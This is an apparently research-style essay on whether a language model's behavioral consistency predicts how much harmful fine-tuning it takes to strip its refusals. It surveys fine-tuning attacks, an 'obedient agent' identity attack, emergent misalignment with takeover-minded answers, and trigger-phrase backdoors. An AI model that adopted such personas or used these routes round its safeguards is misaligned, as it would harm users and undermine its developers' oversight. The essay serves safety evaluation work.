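# Behavioral consistency as a predictor of language models' robustness to harmful fine-tuning

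## Consistency, harmful fine-tuning and the claim that links them

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who can train a model further can weaken or remove that behavior. A developer who is about to publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), or sell customers the ability to fine-tune it, would like to know in advance which of two candidate models will keep its safety behavior longer. An ordinary safety test does not show this, because two models may each refuse 98 of 100 harmful requests at release, yet one may need ten times as much further training as the other before it complies.

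The direct way to find out which of two models is more robust to harmful fine-tuning is to attack both and compare the results. *Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) points out that such a test usually requires making the change whose effects the tester wants to predict. The paper instead proposes a score computed from the model's internal activations. A simpler candidate is behavioral consistency, which anyone who can send prompts to a model can measure. It is the degree to which a model's behavior stays the same when a request keeps its meaning but its wording, the persona assigned to the model, the context or the random sampling changes.

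A wrong guess about a model's robustness does the most harm when the weights are public. OpenAI could roll back its April 2025 update of GPT-4o after outside testers found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million monthly downloads. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses these two cases to show that releasing weights is irreversible. It also argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make them harder to remove. If that is right, no model can pass a yes-or-no test of robustness, and the useful measure is the number of training steps or examples, or the amount of compute, needed to push a model's harmful-response rate past a fixed threshold while the model stays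 capable.

### How a model learns to refuse, and how fine-tuning changes it

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Post-training then uses example conversations and feedback on which answers are better to train the model to answer questions, and it also produces most of the model's refusal behavior.

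According to the persona selection model, which *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) summarizes, a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pretraining. Post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users can still request a different persona, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants (one of the roles in the paper's tests), and a tester can check whether the model still declines the harmful requests it declines as the Assistant.

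Fine-tuning is more training on a smaller set of examples. Given user messages u₁ … uₘ and target answers a₁ … aₘ, it adjusts the weights θ to minimize

−Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ),

which means making the target answers more probable. The procedure is the same whether the target is a refusal or a set of instructions for a crime. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

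W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

Here r is the rank, the narrow dimension of A and B, and α scales the addition. If W is a square matrix with 4,096 rows, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B together hold about 131,000, under 1% as many. This is why people can fine-tune fairly large models on modest hardware.

Harmful fine-tuning uses examples of harmful behavior. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data but can weaken safety behavior by accident. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked this weakening as they trained the open model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless instructions from the Dolly dataset. Early on, the weights moved quickly in a direction associated with harmful answers, but the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Then the movement slowed and the score dropped below 1. Wang and colleagues connect this to the idea of a safety basin,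 a region of weights around the safety-trained model within which random changes leave its refusals intact. This implies that two models can both appear safe after a few training steps and then fail at quite different points.

Testers score the result by refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines, or by attack success rate (ASR), the share that it answers harmfully after an attack. The two need not add up to 100%. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, counted the share of 440 unsafe instructions that fine-tuned models fulfilled. One answer that counted as fulfilling a hate-speech request was essentially harmless. Graded scores are meant to distinguish such answers from more harmful ones. The StrongREJECT score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how compliant, specific and convincing an answer is. Hossain,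 Kowal and colleagues (2026) use it in *TamperBench*, their benchmark of 21 open models.

Chance also affects the measured result. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Llama model on the same harmless data with different random seeds, and at one checkpoint the share of unsafe requests fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. A single attack run per model is therefore weak evidence for ranking two models with similar scores.

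### What ten examples did in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made harmful fine-tuning a research topic with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained two safety-trained models for five passes on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. GPT-4 then graded the models' answers to 330 other harmful instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. With a hundred examples, the shares were 91.8% and 80.0%. The ten-example attack cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five weight updates on Llama.

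Another experiment by Qi and colleagues bears more closely on consistency. They wrote ten training conversations with no harmful content, in which the model adopts a new identity as an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out innocent tasks. Before training, neither GPT-3.5 Turbo nor Llama gave a single worst-grade answer when a system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation) assigned it this identity. After training, the rate reached 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama. Two models and one persona are too few to refute a correlation, but the results show that a model can resist a role assigned in a prompt and still give harmful answers after being trained on that role.

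Fine-tuning on ordinary data also weakened safety, though less. After one pass over Alpaca, a standard set of harmless instructions, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses given the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

The basic result has held up on newer models. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, applied LoRA attacks to six models from 2024 with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A hundred harmful examples cut the refusal rate from above 0.9 to near zero on every model. The number of examples needed before the attack began to work differed between models, and consistency can only predict robustness if robustness varies. One common explanation for the general fragility is shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response.

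### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o began giving alarming answers to questions unrelated to code after they fine-tuned it on code with security holes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes answers that expressed willingness to harm people and goals such as taking over the world. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. Broadly harmful behavior after narrow training became known as emergent misalignment. According to the persona account, insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious character than from a competent assistant, so training on it shifts the model toward that character.

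As of 2026, the effect appears real but inconsistent across models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code with two random seeds each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect on both seeds. The effect appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill being taught.

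Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on thirteen datasets in November. For each harmful behavior they measured how much of the remaining room for getting worse the model used up:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. This conflicts less with Schreiber and Goldstein than it seems to, because the largest model here has 70 billion parameters and most of the data was not code. The near-zero result may be weak evidence about Qwen3.8's character. The LoRA setup changed attention weights in only 16 of the model's 64 layers, which may have weakened the attack. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

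Emergent misalignment and loss of refusal are different outcomes, and a study should not substitute one for the other. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B scored 0.217 on emergent misalignment while its refusal rate rose by almost four percentage points. Attack cost, as defined above, concerns harmful answers to harmful requests.

Schreiber and Goldstein also report that models with better initial alignment scores lost more during insecure-code training (r = −0.60), and the pattern held after controlling for model size. Part of this may be arithmetic, since a model that starts with a higher score has further to fall, and they allow that it may reflect general sensitivity to fine-tuning. Still, the correlation is the opposite of what we would expect if good behavior before training predicted durability.

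### The claim

For a model m, let C(m) be its consistency score and R(m) its refusal rate, both measured before any attack. Let K(m) be its attack cost, for instance the smallest number of harmful examples after which ASR passes a fixed threshold while the model keeps most of its capability. The claim is:

**Across models with equal R, a higher C goes with a higher K.**

Suppose ten models each refuse about 95% of harmful requests. A tester ranks them by consistency, then fine-tunes each one on harmful examples and records how many it takes to reach an attack success rate of 50%. If the claim is true, the more consistent models should generally need more examples.

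Holding the refusal rate equal matters because a model that refuses everything is perfectly consistent but useless. *HARC* (2026) provides an example. It attacked several defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B and checked ASR every 20 steps. The version with the HARC defense failed within about 160 harmful examples, and the one with the circuit breakers defense resisted partially up to about 400. The version with the RepBend defense kept an ASR of zero throughout, but only because it already refused nearly all inputs, including harmless ones. Without a check on harmless requests, that version would have looked like the strongest support for the claim.

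Consistency here also means making the same decision, whatever the phrasing. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful instructions, and half of its responses opened with "I cannot provide information". They found that models learn a fixed refusal about as fast as an arbitrary fixed sentence, within roughly 100 steps, and that continued benign fine-tuning easily overwrites it. A score that rewarded identical wording could therefore rank the most fragile models highest. Refusals written for each specific request were more durable, but the harmful-response rate of a Mistral-7B model trained on them still rose from about 11% to 70% after continued fine-tuning.

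Two weaker claims sit close to this one and are easy to mistake for it. One is that consistent models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal and leave the weights untouched. Resistance to prompts and resistance to tampering can come apart. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), models that learned their persona from the start of pretraining withstood jailbreaks better than the baselines, yet lost the most jailbreak resistance when the experimenters directly disrupted the refusal mechanism. (Their broader values got worse but survived, which is some comfort to the persona account.)

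Another claim is that training a model to be consistent makes it safer. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) supports this. Training two models to respond safely whatever persona a prompt assigned gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of the methods compared, even on direct harmful requests with no persona. But this result describes the models before any further fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would survive fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples.

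The evidence for the claim is so far indirect, since no published study appears to have scored models' consistency before harmful fine-tuning and compared those scores with the effort needed to break each model. Costa and Vicente studied a related question, how fine-tuning affects consistency. They had four large models answer 30 moral questions in each of 100 personas, ten times per question, and measured how repeatable the answers were. Repeatability fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. These results show that fine-tuning damages consistency, and that harmful data damages it somewhat more, but they don't test whether a model's initial consistency predicts how hard it is to break later.

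## Work out what the claim predicts

Whether consistency should predict how much harmful fine-tuning a model can withstand depends on where the consistency comes from. A model may decline the same requests under a hundred wordings because training gave it a settled character, or because training taught it to reflexively refuse anything resembling a dangerous request. Both kinds of model could get the same consistency score, but there is no reason to expect them to withstand harmful fine-tuning equally well. A settled character might also make a model easier to corrupt as a whole once fine-tuning starts to change it.

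### A stable character as a strong prior

The best argument for the claim starts from the persona selection model, described in Anthropic's post *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). In its formal version, the characters that a language model learns in pretraining form a probability distribution, which includes many versions of the Assistant, some helpful, some rude and some manipulative. Each later training example is evidence about which version the Assistant is. If the example pairs an input x with an output y, the versions that would answer x with y gain probability and the others lose it.

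This explains why insecure code framed as educational did not cause emergent misalignment, since writing it for a good reason is poor evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues cite the same result for training prompts that simply ask for insecure code.

On this view, harmful fine-tuning supplies evidence for a harmful Assistant, and a model whose earlier training made the safe Assistant very probable needs more of that evidence before the harmful one becomes more likely. Oliver Daniels made a similar argument in a comment on *Context Awareness*, a 2026 post about an experiment in which most of the characters trained into two small models reduced later emergent misalignment. Daniels described character training as "hardening a persona", so that inducing a different persona takes more optimization steps. The post also considers a less psychological version, in which any well-defined character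 concentrates a model's behavior and fine-tuning has to overcome that concentration, whatever the character is like. Another commenter suggested that any extra fine-tuning makes a model slower to respond to the next round, in which case the effect has nothing to do with character.

In the full statement of the persona selection model, post-training leaves a distribution over Assistants, and each conversation shifts that distribution further. The Assistant is not assumed to be one coherent character across contexts. On this account, many-shot jailbreaks, which fill a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, work because the examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything. To derive the claim that consistency predicts robustness to harmful fine-tuning, we have to add the assumption that when a model's behavior changes little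 across personas and contexts, little probability remains on harmful Assistants. This assumption is plausible, but nobody has shown that it holds.

### A toy calculation

A small calculation shows how much a strong prior would help if fine-tuning worked this way. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

Suppose that only two characters are possible, a safe one and a harmful one, and that each harmful training example is three times as probable under the harmful character. If the odds in favor of the safe character start at O to 1, Bayes' rule reduces them to O/3ⁿ after n examples. They become even when

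n = ln O / ln 3.

A model that starts at odds of 99:1 reaches even odds after about 4.2 examples, and one that starts at 9,999:1 does so after about 8.4. Making the starting odds a hundred times better adds only about 4.2 examples, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of those odds.

An ordinary safety test would barely distinguish these two models. Suppose that each answer comes from one of the two characters, drawn at these odds, and that only the harmful character complies. On 300 harmful requests, we would expect three harmful answers from the 99:1 model and most likely none from the 9,999:1 model, for refusal rates of 99% and 100%. That difference is weak evidence for ranking one model above the other, because if two identical models gave three harmful answers between them, all three would come from the same model a quarter of the time. The test would also usually fail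 to distinguish the 9,999:1 model from one at 999,999:1, which would withstand about 12.6 examples, because both would almost always refuse all 300 requests.

A consistency test could distinguish two models that behave alike under plain requests. Suppose a prompt assigns a villainous persona, and this shifts the odds by a factor of 27, as much as three harmful training examples would. The odds fall to about 3.7:1 for the weaker model and 370:1 for the stronger one, so the weaker model complies with about 64 of the 300 requests and the stronger one with about one. The model whose behavior changes less also takes more harmful examples to break. Rewording a request without adding pressure would not separate them this way. So if the account is right, variation across personas and contexts should predict how many harmful examples an attack needs better than variation across paraphrases does.

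This only works if prompts and training act on the same thing inside the model, and some evidence suggests they do. Marks and colleagues cite research on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that correspond to traits such as "evil". System prompts, examples in the prompt and training data all shift models along the same directions. However, the obedient-agent role that Qi and colleagues tested left both models' safeguards intact when used as a prompt but broke them when used as training data.

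The closest published relative of the toy calculation concerns examples in a prompt, with no change to the weights. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treated a language model as a Bayesian learner that begins with a prior probability for each of several tasks. After n examples of one task, the expected probability of the next example is

[(P⁺)ⁿ⁺¹ρ⁺ + (P⁻)ⁿ⁺¹ρ⁻] / [(P⁺)ⁿρ⁺ + (P⁻)ⁿρ⁻].

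ρ⁺ is the prior of the task the examples come from, P⁺ is the probability of an example under that task, and ρ⁻ and P⁻ are the same quantities for the alternative. In practice they also multiplied n by a fitted efficiency factor, because some examples carry more information than others.

This formula extrapolated well on small models trained on synthetic data. Given the first 5% of a learning curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the best of three rivals, although the rivals fitted complete curves about as well. Arora and colleagues then compared the pretrained and safety-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behavior but had not made it harder to learn from examples. In terms of the toy model, post-training raised O and left the 3 unchanged. The stable-character account needs this kind of protection,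 which grows only with the logarithm of O.

### Why gradient descent need not follow Bayes' rule

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps. Nothing guarantees that the result matches a Bayesian update, and the attack figures from Qi and colleagues suggest that it doesn't. With ten examples, the odds against a worst-grade answer from Llama-2-7b-Chat fell from 332:1 to even, a factor of about 1.8 per example. The factor for GPT-3.5 Turbo is almost the same. At that rate, another ninety examples should have raised the share of worst-grade answers to practically 100% for both models, but both fell short, and Llama reached only 80%. Some of the shortfall may come from the grading, since a model can comply and still give an answer too weak to get the worst grade. The comparison is also complicated by the five passes over the same examples, because repeated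 examples don't count as new evidence in a Bayesian update.

Gradient descent can also change how much a strong prior is worth. Keep the two characters, but let training adjust a single number, the log-odds of the harmful character, in small steps. If σ is that character's current probability, and it still makes each example three times as probable, the size of each step is proportional to

2σ(1 − σ) / (1 + 2σ).

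When σ is tiny, so is the step, because the harmful character contributes almost nothing to the model's predictions. Getting to even odds from 9,999:1 then takes about 84 times as many steps as from 99:1, whereas under Bayes' rule it took twice as many examples. But if the safe character would never produce such an example, the step is proportional to 1 − σ, and starting from 9,999:1 takes only about 1.8 times as many steps.

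Real models have billions of adjustable weights, so neither ratio should be read as a forecast for them. The model with the stronger prior lasts longer in all of these versions, but how much longer varies. Researchers should therefore trust the order of the models more than the size of the gaps between them, and should expect the gaps to depend on how blatant the attack data are.

Marks and colleagues describe the view that fine-tuning simply conditions a predictive model on new evidence as "somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence". One of their observations fits this view poorly. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that assigned a task the model tends to prefer to heads and a repugnant one to tails. When asked to predict how the user's coin had landed, the model put 88% on heads and 1% on tails. Across variants of this test, the underlying pretrained model typically stayed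 near 50%. If training had only revised the distribution over Assistants, it should not have changed the prediction about the user's coin.

Fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct, rather than just change which one it chooses. Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse. When GPT-4o answered their moral questionnaire in its hundred roles, it chose the two ends of the rating scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. When they asked the original models to play toxic characters, those characters gave low ratings to care and fairness, while the models trained on insecure code kept both high. The new behavior therefore does not look like a switch to any of the toxic characters they tried. If training mostly damages characters, the starting odds may matter less than how well the safe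 character withstands the damage, which the toy model does not include.

### A surface habit

A model may behave consistently because of a simple habit rather than its character. Training on thousands of refusals can teach it to open its reply to any dangerous-looking request with the same few words. This habit would be steady across wordings, personas and repeated samples because so little in it can vary. The evidence for shallow safety alignment makes this a serious possibility.

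Marks and colleagues describe a harmless habit of this sort. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They attribute this to a strong bias toward answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. A model with such a bias would score well on a consistency test that used only the first word of each answer.

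If refusals work this way, fine-tuning only has to change their opening words, because there is no underlying character to displace. It may do that about as quickly in a model with very uniform refusals as in one whose refusals vary slightly. At equal refusal rates, the predicted correlation between consistency and the amount of fine-tuning an attack needs is about zero. The correlation could even be slightly negative if the most uniform refusals are also the ones that depend most on their opening words. Zhang and colleagues found that refusals written for each request outlast stock phrases, which is some evidence for a negative correlation.

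It is hard to tell a habit from a character because the persona selection model can also explain much of the evidence for a habit. Marks and colleagues explain that once an answer has begun with something like "Sure, here's", the most probable continuation is one from an Assistant who is complying. In the toy model, those opening words are further evidence for the harmful character.

The two accounts do predict different variation across models. If character is the cause, some models should return to refusing after a tester forces a compliant opening, and these should tend to be the consistent models that are also hard to attack. If habit is the cause, nearly all models should keep complying, and consistency should not predict the exceptions.

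### A single lever

A unified character could also make a model less robust. If one internal variable governs how a model behaves everywhere, training that changes its behavior in one area changes it in every area. A model made of loosely related habits might lose only the habit that the fine-tuning targets.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present evidence for such a variable in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-5 play an evil assistant and answer 6,000 ordinary questions in each of three areas (health, careers and car maintenance). One answer advised a user with an aching ankle to let it fester. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on these answers and, for comparison, on wrong advice with no particular character. They scored misalignment by counting only clear intent to harm and illegal or plainly unethical suggestions.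 The evil answers produced much stronger misalignment than the wrong advice, which left the score near zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, barely changed after training on the evil answers but fell after training on the wrong advice, so the misalignment did not come from lost ability.

Part of the difference may come from the models copying the style of their training data, because the evil answers display the malice that the score measures. Other experiments, including the one in *Context Awareness*, did find some emergent misalignment after training on bad advice, and the strict score may explain why the results differ. Still, the trained characters carried over to areas missing from the training data, although the evil character did so more weakly than characters that flattered users or made up facts.

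Su and colleagues also trained models on 500 malicious answers to questions that began with a trigger phrase, mixed with 500 benign answers to the same questions without it. Without the phrase, the Llama model refused 95% of harmful requests and the Qwen model 97%. With the phrase and a prompt written to suit the evil character, the attack succeeded 89% of the time on Llama and 95% on Qwen. A consistency test that didn't include the trigger could have rated both models as stable.

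*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives more direct evidence that changing a model's internal representations changes how misaligned it becomes. It identified a small set of directions in a model's activations that existed before fine-tuning and were shared across four unrelated domains. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model without such fine-tuning raised it to as much as 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains made the misalignment worse, as we would expect if each new domain is further evidence about one character. Marks and colleagues cite an earlier example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. The feature also responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining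 text. Turning it up increased misalignment, and turning it down reduced it.

Fine-tuning seems to move the Assistant more than other roles. Researchers located between 48 and 200 roles in the activations of several open models, before and after narrow fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment. All the roles moved in broadly the same direction, but the Assistant and the model's default voice often moved farther than the rest. Within every model family, the misalignment rate rose as the Assistant moved away from the other roles, though only the Qwen family had enough fine-tuned models for a meaningful significance test. The shared movement also appeared in a control model that stayed aligned, so it isn't by itself a sign of corruption.

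These experiments support the existence of a lever, but they don't show that it is bigger in consistent models, because none of them compared models that were consistent before the attack with models that were not. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) also notes that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the fine-tuned character will be.

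A model's type of character may matter as much as how firmly the model holds it. In the experiment that Daniels commented on, training Llama to be sarcastic made it far more vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning, perhaps because a sarcastic assistant would give blatantly bad advice.

The prediction for attack cost depends on which categories of harm the training data cover. Take a safety test with ten equally large categories and a threshold of 50% ASR over the whole test. If the training data cover only fraud, a model with separate habits might end up complying with every fraud request and nothing else. Its ASR would then stop at 10%, below the threshold. A model with one character would start complying in all ten categories and could cross the threshold quickly, so higher consistency would go with a lower attack cost. If the training data cover all ten categories, most of this difference disappears,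 and a strong prior could again give the consistent model the higher attack cost. Both effects can also occur in the same model, which then takes more fine-tuning to change but fails in every category once it does. To detect this, a tester needs the ASR for each category and at least one attack that trains on a single category.

The table gives each account's prediction for models with equal refusal rates.

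| Account | Predicted correlation between consistency and attack cost | Distinguishing observation |
|---|---|---|
| Stable character | Positive, and stronger for persona and context tests than for paraphrases | Consistent models more often return to refusing after a forced compliant opening, and need more harmful examples to break |
| Surface habit | About zero | Nearly all models keep complying after a forced compliant opening, and consistent ones lose their refusals as fast as the rest |
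| Single lever | Negative if the attack data cover one category of harm; near zero or positive if they cover all | After training on one category, consistent models also fail in the categories left out |

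## Measure how consistently a model behaves

A tester needs a separate consistency score for each kind of prompt variation to find out whether consistency across personas and contexts predicts robustness to harmful fine-tuning better than consistency across paraphrases does. The tester has to decide what to vary between prompts, which feature of the answers to compare and how to turn the comparisons into a number. Each decision can change which of two models looks more consistent.

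### What to vary

The simplest test is to send exactly the same prompt several times. How much the answers differ depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how likely the software is to pick a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model, the judge, labeled every answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label. Among answers at the same temperature, the average share of such requests was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

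Part of this variation comes from the labels. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The judge also sometimes labeled identical answers differently. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels for nine of those requests.

A model's consistency score also depends on which requests are tested. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. By this standard, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text were unstable, and none of the 15 about self-harm were. Most models will look inconsistent on a test with many borderline requests, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same requests.

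Answers to the same jailbreak prompt can vary even more. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, sampled ten answers to each prompt and found that the harmfulness scores spanned the full scale from 0 to 1 for nearly one prompt in five.

One answer per prompt is often enough at temperature 0. Larsen found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Even the majority label of three answers matched only 94.8% of the time at temperature 1.

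Paraphrase tests change the wording of a request but keep its meaning. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests five models on 370 harmful requests, each in five forms: the original, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. The researchers prepared all the forms in advance because a safety-trained model asked to rephrase a harmful request may refuse or distort it. Every model received the same texts at temperature 0.

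Average refusal rates hardly differed between the forms, but decisions on individual requests did. The two GPT models refused some forms but not others for 15% to 18% of requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 38.6%. For 5% to 13% of requests, depending on the model, the model answered the original safely but gave a harmful answer to at least one other form. No form was reliably the most dangerous. Six of the 20 comparisons between a rewritten form and the original showed a statistically significant difference, in most cases a reduction in harmful answers.

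To see whether chance could explain this, Zhou and colleagues sent the original form of the requests five times to two of the models. No request went from a safe answer to a harmful one, even though 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in wording. The 7.8% that Larsen found at temperature 0 is not directly comparable, because Larsen counted any change among three labels, while Zhou and colleagues counted only new harmful answers. Larsen also tested smaller models and left the judge at temperature 1, which adds randomness, while Zhou and colleagues ran theirs at 0.

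A paraphrase test also has to check that the meaning stayed the same, because a model that answers a request made harmless by rewriting isn't being inconsistent. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the judge decided that 92% of the back-translated paraphrases kept the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions did. The problem was small in this study. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a harmful answer to at least one form of 27.8% of requests, and the figure was 25.9% when the researchers dropped the forms that had lost their intent.

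On average, testing one form of each request found 53% of the requests that a model answered harmfully in at least one of the five forms, and testing three forms found 85%. Even five forms may understate the effect of wording, because three of the four rewritten forms relied on the same translation software.

Persona tests assign the model a character, usually in the system prompt. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models system prompts describing the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). None of the models gave a harmful answer to plain harmful requests under any of these personas. A consistency test built from ordinary personas and plain requests would therefore have given all seven a perfect score. Telling them apart takes more pressure, such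 as a malicious persona or a jailbreak.

Park and colleagues also tested the models with three jailbreak methods. They prepared each jailbreak against the model without a persona, then reused the same text with each persona. Under one method, the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B rose from 2% without a persona to 58% with the conscientious one. The same persona raised the rate by only four percentage points under another method and did not raise it under the third. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and method, at least one persona raised the attack success rate.

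With the model and the attack held fixed, the effects of the personas were fairly stable. Park and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each persona for Llama-2-13B, and the five traits ranked in the same order by average ASR as they had with the original descriptions, from openness (highest) to agreeableness (lowest). The ASRs themselves were less stable, with the paraphrases averaging 6 to 17 points above the original description for every trait. Everyday roles also changed the ASR, which started at 14%. The role of a philosophy tutor raised it by 50 points, and that of a performance engineer lowered it by 10. No single persona can therefore serve as the hard case for every model, so a useful test needs a varied set of personas and more than one kind of pressure.

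The last kind of variation is the model's setting. Most consistency tests use chat, but models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. A character trained in chat seems to carry over only partly to agent tasks. Three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters were each trained to adopt ten personas, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. A classifier trained on chat answers identified the personas in chat with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.86 to 0.94. On emails that the same models wrote during simulated agent tasks, the score dropped to between 0.29 and 0.55, while guessing would give about 0.09.

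Most of the drop seems to come from the agent setting, because the classifier's scores were higher when the models only had to draft an email, with no tools or agent instructions. Some of the drop could also be because the classifier wasn't trained on emails. The personas mostly concerned style, and refusals might carry over to agent tasks better or worse than style does. Still, a high consistency score in chat is weak evidence about how the same model will behave as an agent.

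### What to compare

Refusals are the easiest behavior to compare, but a model that refuses less often can also give fewer harmful answers. When Zhou and colleagues translated their requests into Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 58.6%, and the share of answers with useful harmful content also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%. Harmful content is the closer match to attack cost, which depends on harmful answers, and recording both labels takes little extra work.

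Harmless requests help show why a model consistently refuses harmful ones. A model that recognizes harm should answer a harmless request however it is worded, while the decisions of a model that reacts to dangerous-looking words should depend on the phrasing. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 250 harmless prompts, many of which look dangerous. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of the prompts were answered in their original form but refused in at least one other form. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) provides about 10,000 harmless prompts for such tests, in clusters of near-equivalent wordings.

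A tester can also compare the positions a model takes before and after a challenge. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) asked models for a position and then challenged it with a philosophical argument. In one example, they asked whether the model's commitment to avoiding harm is reasonable, then argued that, according to Daniel Dennett's theory of consciousness, such a commitment is only a story constructed after the fact. A judge labeled each position as held, partly abandoned or fully abandoned. The share of the 90 questions on which a model at least partly abandoned its position ranged from 23% (Nemotron 3 Super) to 87% (Ministral 8B).

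Stance tests measure more than refusal, but they are harder to grade. Two people who labeled the same 30 answers agreed only 70% of the time on whether the model had held its position. Results from one exchange also didn't generalize well to longer conversations. Nemotron gave way least often after the first argument, but it got worse in 32% of cases after a second argument, the highest share among the four models tested this way. This is partly because a model that rarely gives way at first has more room to get worse.

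Numerical ratings can show shifts too small to change a decision. They can be the model's own answers to a questionnaire or a judge's harmfulness scores, such as those from StrongREJECT. Questionnaires take few resources and need no judge, but how a model rates moral statements may be only weakly related to whether it helps with a crime.

### How to score agreement

Suppose a tester sends N requests in k wordings each and sorts the answers into categories such as refusal and compliance. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of answers to request i that fall in category j. The pairwise agreement for that request is the share of pairs of answers that match:

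Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / [k(k − 1)].

The average over all requests, P̄, is the raw agreement. If almost every answer is a refusal, most pairs will match whether or not the model treats different wordings of a request alike. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. If pⱼ is the share of all answers in category j, two answers drawn at random match with probability

Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ²,

and kappa is the part of the possible agreement beyond chance that the model achieves:

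κ = (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement within each request, and 0 means no more than chance would give.

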